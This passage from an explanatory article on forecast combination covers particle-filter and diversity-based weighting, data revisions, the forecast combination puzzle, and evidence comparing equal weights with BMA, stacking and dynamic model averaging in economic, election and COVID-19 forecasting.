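The average over the particles gives the weights for the next forecast, and their spread shows how uncertain those weights are. DMA does not measure this uncertainty. The particle method needs more computation than DMA and more assumptions, such as how fast the hidden scores drift.

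Luo and colleagues also let the current forecasts influence the weights. They add a term to each hidden score that is proportional to the model's *diversity*, its share of the squared differences between all pairs of forecasts. For forecasts of 2%, 3% and 5%, the diversities are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.46. If the coefficient on diversity is 1, the term multiplies the odds of the 5% model against the 3% model by 1.33. Su and colleagues' regularised pool does the opposite, reducing the weight of forecasts far from the consensus. An unusual forecast can contain new information or be wrong, so the coefficient has to be learned from the data. It was consistently positive in Luo and colleagues' tests.

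Their method forecast the monthly oil price better at every horizon than equal weights, BMA and the same kind of hidden process without diversity. It also did better for US inflation and GDP growth. One BMA benchmark used a 24-month moving window, so the comparison was not only with slow-moving weights. These results come from two datasets in the study that introduced the method, and other forecasters would need to replicate them before preferring a particle filter to the much simpler DMA.

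### Revised data

Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after the first estimate, and each revision changes the scores used to compute the weights. In the three-model example, the log score of the 3% model minus that of the 2% model is y − 2.5, where y is inflation in percent. Revising y by 0.1 percentage points therefore changes the log odds between these two models by 0.1, as much as five quarters in which one model's log score is 0.02 higher than the other's.

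Forgetting makes revisions to old data less important for the weights. But revised data also change the models' coefficients and therefore all their later forecasts. A forecaster who wants weights based on the revised data has to rerun the whole recursion, which removes the convenience of updating. It is also unclear which version of the data should be used to score the forecasts. A forecaster who wants to predict the first estimate should keep the original scores.

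Data revisions can also make a method look more accurate in historical tests than it would have been at the time. Hoogerheide and colleagues call their GDP test "pseudo-real-time" because it withheld later quarters from the models but used one final version of the data. Forecasters in 1990 had less accurate figures for the preceding quarters, so they might not have seen the early warning of a recession.

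### Forecasters who join or leave

The updating formulas assume a fixed list of models, but surveys gain and lose participants every quarter. Bernaciak and Griffin suggest basing a new participant's starting weight on a few initial scores, and note that there is no clear rule for how large the weight should be. The choice matters less under DMA, where the influence of the starting weights fades over time, than under BMA, where it does not.

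When a forecaster misses a quarter, leaving the log score at zero is a serious mistake, because if the others typically score −1.4, the zero multiplies the absent forecaster's odds by about 4. A neutral alternative is to give the absent forecaster the density that the rest of the combination gave the outcome, which leaves that forecaster's weight unchanged. Bernaciak and Griffin propose predicting the missing score from the forecaster's own record. Their method is better if the forecaster is consistently good or bad, but a short record makes the prediction unreliable.

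## Deciding whether to use it instead of a simple average

A simple average gives every model the same weight. It needs no priors, marginal likelihoods or past forecasts, yet it is often more accurate than methods that use all three. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. They tested many ways of weighting point forecasts, and Steel reports that the best ones often used little or none of the data.

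Simple combinations still do well in competitions. In the M4 competition, which had 100,000 time series, an equal-weight average ranked third for yearly series and a median of four simple models ranked sixth for point forecasts, according to *Forecast combinations*. The second-place method did learn its weights, but from the whole collection of series, and most forecasters have only one.

### What it costs to estimate a weight

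Suppose two unbiased forecasts of inflation have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Write D for the variance of the difference between the two errors, σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂. The best weight is then w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/D, and completing the square gives

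V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² D.

Equal weights therefore cost (½ − w*)² D. Estimating the weight has a cost too, because the estimate varies from sample to sample. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that this adds var(w) × D to the error variance if the estimate is independent of the current forecasts. If the estimate is also right on average, equal weights win whenever

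(w* − ½)² < var(w).

With n past errors, a regression gives an estimate whose variance is about V(w*)/(nD). Estimation therefore raises the error variance by a fraction 1/n. Setting this cost equal to the cost of equal weights gives the break-even sample size:

n = 4σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)².

The table shows the results when the first forecast's error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the correlation is 0.5.

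| Standard deviation of second error | Best weight on first forecast | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights | Break-even sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 | None |
| 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.818 | 0.828 | 82 |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.871 | 0.910 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.964 | 1.188 | 4 |

If the second error is 10% larger than the first, a forecaster needs 82 quarters of data, or more than 20 years, before an estimated weight gives more accurate forecasts than equal weights. If it is 20% larger, 22 quarters are enough. In that case, the error variance with 10 quarters of data is 0.958 with an estimated weight and 0.910 with equal weights. With 100 quarters, the estimated weight lowers it to 0.880, only 3% below equal weights. The approximation understates the error variance of estimated weights in very short records, so the 4 in the last row is too low.

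Claeskens and colleagues also point out that forecasters usually estimate the weights and the models from the same data, so the weights are correlated with the forecasts. A combination of two unbiased forecasts can then be biased. Estimated "optimal" weights are therefore not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even the better of the two forecasts.

A cruder estimate of the weights can do better. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) recommend ignoring the correlation between the errors, which makes each weight proportional to 1/σ². In the third row of the table, this gives a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.68 and a slightly higher error variance of 0.880, but the estimate is much more stable. If the errors are normally distributed, it matches equal weights after about 7 quarters, while the full formula takes about 22 and overtakes the cruder estimate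 only after about 70.

### How much better weights can gain

With m forecasts there are m − 1 free weights, and estimating them from n observations raises the error variance by a fraction of about (m − 1)/n. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, showed how much the best weights could gain over equal weights. If all the forecasts have the same error variance and neither the correlations between their errors nor the best weights are negative, equal weights give an error variance at most 11% higher than the best weights with three forecasts, and at most 25% higher with four.

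Those maximums require two forecasts with uncorrelated errors, which is unrealistic because most forecasters fail to predict the same events. Among 1,229 pairs of participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Elliott found only one negative correlation and few below 0.4. If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.4 instead of zero, the maximum for three forecasts falls below 5%. Estimated weights would then take more than 40 quarters to outperform a simple average.

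Elliott also tested this on the survey's forecasts of real GDP, using 9,015 groups of three forecasters. After fitting the weights to the first two-thirds of each group's record, Elliott compared them with equal weights on the rest. Equal weights won in 64% of groups. (The groups share many members, so this is much less evidence than 9,015 separate tests.)

A compromise between the full average and fitted weights was to average every subset of two or three forecasters and keep the average with the best record. The compromise was the least accurate of the three methods in 12% of groups, compared with 29% for the full average and 59% for fitted weights. The full average was most often the best, in 45% of groups.

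Estimation error in the weights may not be the whole explanation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), which also covers density forecasts, shows that two sets of weights must differ greatly for their forecasts to differ meaningfully in accuracy. Errors in estimating the models can easily hide the effect of the weights. This is consistent with the two-forecast example, where, with a second standard deviation of 1.2, any weight from 0.60 to 0.75 gives an error variance within 1% of the minimum.

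### Why a longer record may not help BMA

BMA doesn't fit its weights to past errors in this way, but the formula for V(w) applies however w is chosen. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, if each model's predictive density is normal with the correct standard deviation, the first model's log score is higher by 0.18 per quarter on average. After 22 quarters the odds in its favour are typically 55 to 1, so its weight is 0.98 and the combination's error variance is 0.99.

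A simple average has an error variance of 0.91. BMA forecasts worse than this, even though it correctly favors the better model, because it gives that model more than the best weight of 0.68. More data makes BMA's forecasts slightly worse by moving the weight closer to 1.

If the first model is true, however, the second forecast adds no information, so the best weight on the first is 1 and BMA converges on it. In this example, that happens when the errors have a correlation of 0.83. BMA's error variance then approaches 1.00, while an equal-weight average has an error variance of 1.11. A forecaster choosing between BMA and a simple average therefore has to judge whether one candidate already contains nearly all the useful information in the others.

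*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) draws a similar distinction between *combining for adaptation*, which aims to match the best individual forecast, and *combining for improvement*, which aims to beat all of them. Qian, Rolling and colleagues argue that using a method without considering which situation applies can cause the puzzle. To address this, they treat the simple average as another candidate forecast.

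A forecaster can do the same in BMA by adding the equal-weight pool to the list of models, as in the earlier coin-toss example. If the pool has prior probability P, BMA gives the whole record at least P times the probability that the pool gives it, because the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. BMA's total log score can therefore fall at most log(1/P) below the pool's. With P at 0.5, that is 0.69 in total, or an average of 0.007 per quarter over 100 quarters. This small maximum loss is guaranteed only for the log score and only for BMA without forgetting.

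### Economic and election forecasts

Graefe and colleagues compared the simple average with ensemble BMA. In their review of economic forecasting, the simple average was more accurate in four of five studies, and ensemble BMA's error was 5% higher on average. When they reanalysed and extended a published study of US presidential elections, ensemble BMA's error was 33% higher. They advise forecasters to prefer simple averages unless there is strong evidence for unequal weights.

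The percentage makes the difference in election forecasts look larger than it is. In the 2004 and 2008 forecasts described earlier, the errors of the two methods differed by only about 0.1 percentage points of the vote. With so few elections, one or two can also determine which method looks better. The economic result is broader, but it rests on only five studies.

The criticised study appears to be the 2012 paper by Montgomery and colleagues. Their 2015 paper, published in the same journal issue as the criticism, comes closest to answering it. In it, they concede that social-science data generally do not suit standard ensemble BMA, but they keep the method and add a minimum-weight constant, c. Since a large enough c gives equal weights, the remaining disagreement is about how much the weights should depend on the models' past performance.

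None of this is a test of standard BMA with shrinkage, which beat equal weights in most of Wright's inflation forecasts.

### Epidemic forecasts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, research teams sent weekly forecasts to shared collections called forecast hubs. Two studies used these forecasts to test whether weighting or selecting models by past performance beats treating them all equally. Neither tested BMA itself, because neither computed posterior model probabilities.

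*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of combining teams' forecasts for US states up to four weeks ahead. Each team submitted a set of quantiles, so both methods combined quantiles instead of densities. The untrained method took the median of all the teams' values at each quantile. The trained method kept the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to exp(−θ × score), where a lower score is better. Each week, the trained method used the θ that would have given the best recent combined forecasts.

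They fixed these settings before a test that ran from May 2021 to March 2022. In that test, the trained method did better than the untrained one for deaths but worse for cases, although it had done better for both during development. In a parallel test on European countries, it did worse for both.

Ray and colleagues attribute the difference between deaths and cases mainly to how consistently the teams performed. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a good model can use case counts as an early signal, and a few teams were consistently accurate. Forecasts of cases have no such signal. In July 2021, only one team predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave receded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The trained method raised this team's weight just as its forecasts failed. The same thing happened with another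 team in the Omicron wave.

Ray and colleagues found in hindsight that limiting each team's weight to 0.2 or 0.3 would have greatly improved the trained forecasts of cases, mostly near the peaks. The US hub adopted a limit of 0.3 in January 2022. About half the European teams covered only a few countries, so picking the ten best overall left many countries with only a few forecasts, which may explain the failure there.

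The median was also safer than the mean. Teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors or faulty data. One such forecast can badly distort an equally weighted mean but hardly moves a median.

*The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) used 52 weeks of forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, and combined the available models in groups of every possible size. Adding models generally made the combined forecast more accurate and its accuracy less dependent on which models it contained. Most of the improvement came between two and four models. Similarly, *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that influenza and COVID-19 forecasts needed more than three models for reliable accuracy.

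Combining only the models with the best recent scores did about as well, on average, as taking the median of all the models. Each week, Becker and colleagues picked the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks and gave them equal weights or weights based on those scores. Some small combinations beat the full set, but there was no clear way to identify them in advance. Combinations of different types of model did no better than combinations of one type.

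Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median. They caution that their data included no clearly poor or near-duplicate models, and that methods which optimise the weights directly might do better than theirs. The study provides little evidence about weights fitted to decades of data, because its record covered only four weeks.

### Choosing by situation

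The table summarises where each method is most suitable. "BMA with strong shrinkage" means regressions with φ between about 1 and 5.

| | Equal weights | BMA with strong shrinkage | Stacking | Dynamic model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of record | Any, including none | Moderate or long | Long compared with the number of models | Long enough to test α on past forecasts |
| Number and similarity of models | Any number of similar accuracy, without near-copies | Many small regressions | A few that differ, with or without near-copies | Several that do well at different times |
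| Stability of the process | Rankings change quickly and unpredictably | Rankings are fairly stable | Rankings are fairly stable | Changes are large and last for many periods |
| Type of forecast | Point, or density after a calibration check | Point or density | Density | Density, or point if the models differ greatly |

With fewer than about 20 outcomes, equal weights are the best default. The two-forecast calculation supports this, and in the simulation by Diebold and colleagues, weights fitted to 20 periods did worse than equal ones. With a longer record and a set of regressions, Wright's inflation results support using BMA with strong shrinkage, but the exchange-rate results were mixed, so it is worth comparing BMA with equal weights first.

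Equal weights work poorly when the list includes bad models. When half the forecasters in the simulation by Diebold and colleagues had much noisier information, equal weights scored far worse than fitted ones. The forecaster should remove bad models or use a method that can give them almost no weight. Near-copies of a model also distort a simple average, because each copy gets as much weight as any other model. Stacking avoids this, and in the simulations by Yao and colleagues it also beat BMA when every candidate was a weak regression. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* also favours stacking over BMA for combining a list of separate models.

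Dynamic averaging is worth trying if the best model usually stays best for much longer than the weights take to adjust. Instability alone is not a reason to use it. In Bernaciak and Griffin's tests, it did far better than BMA on a simulated series with sudden jumps, but worse than simple averages of recently successful models for US inflation. It can fail when a model loses its advantage before its weight has caught up, as the COVID-19 case forecasts show.

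The choice of weights often makes little difference to point forecasts. In the 2005 temperature study, a plain average of the bias-corrected forecasts was almost exactly as accurate as ensemble BMA. The case for unequal weights is stronger for density forecasts, because the weights also affect their width and tails. In the eurozone inflation survey, fitted weights beat equal weights partly because the average forecast had become too narrow.

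Equal weights can produce a well-calibrated density, as they did for US output growth in Rossi and Sekhposyan's tests. If the density's only fault is that it is too wide or too narrow, the forecaster can keep equal weights and rescale the spread. This requires estimating one parameter, compared with 19 free weights for stacking 20 models.
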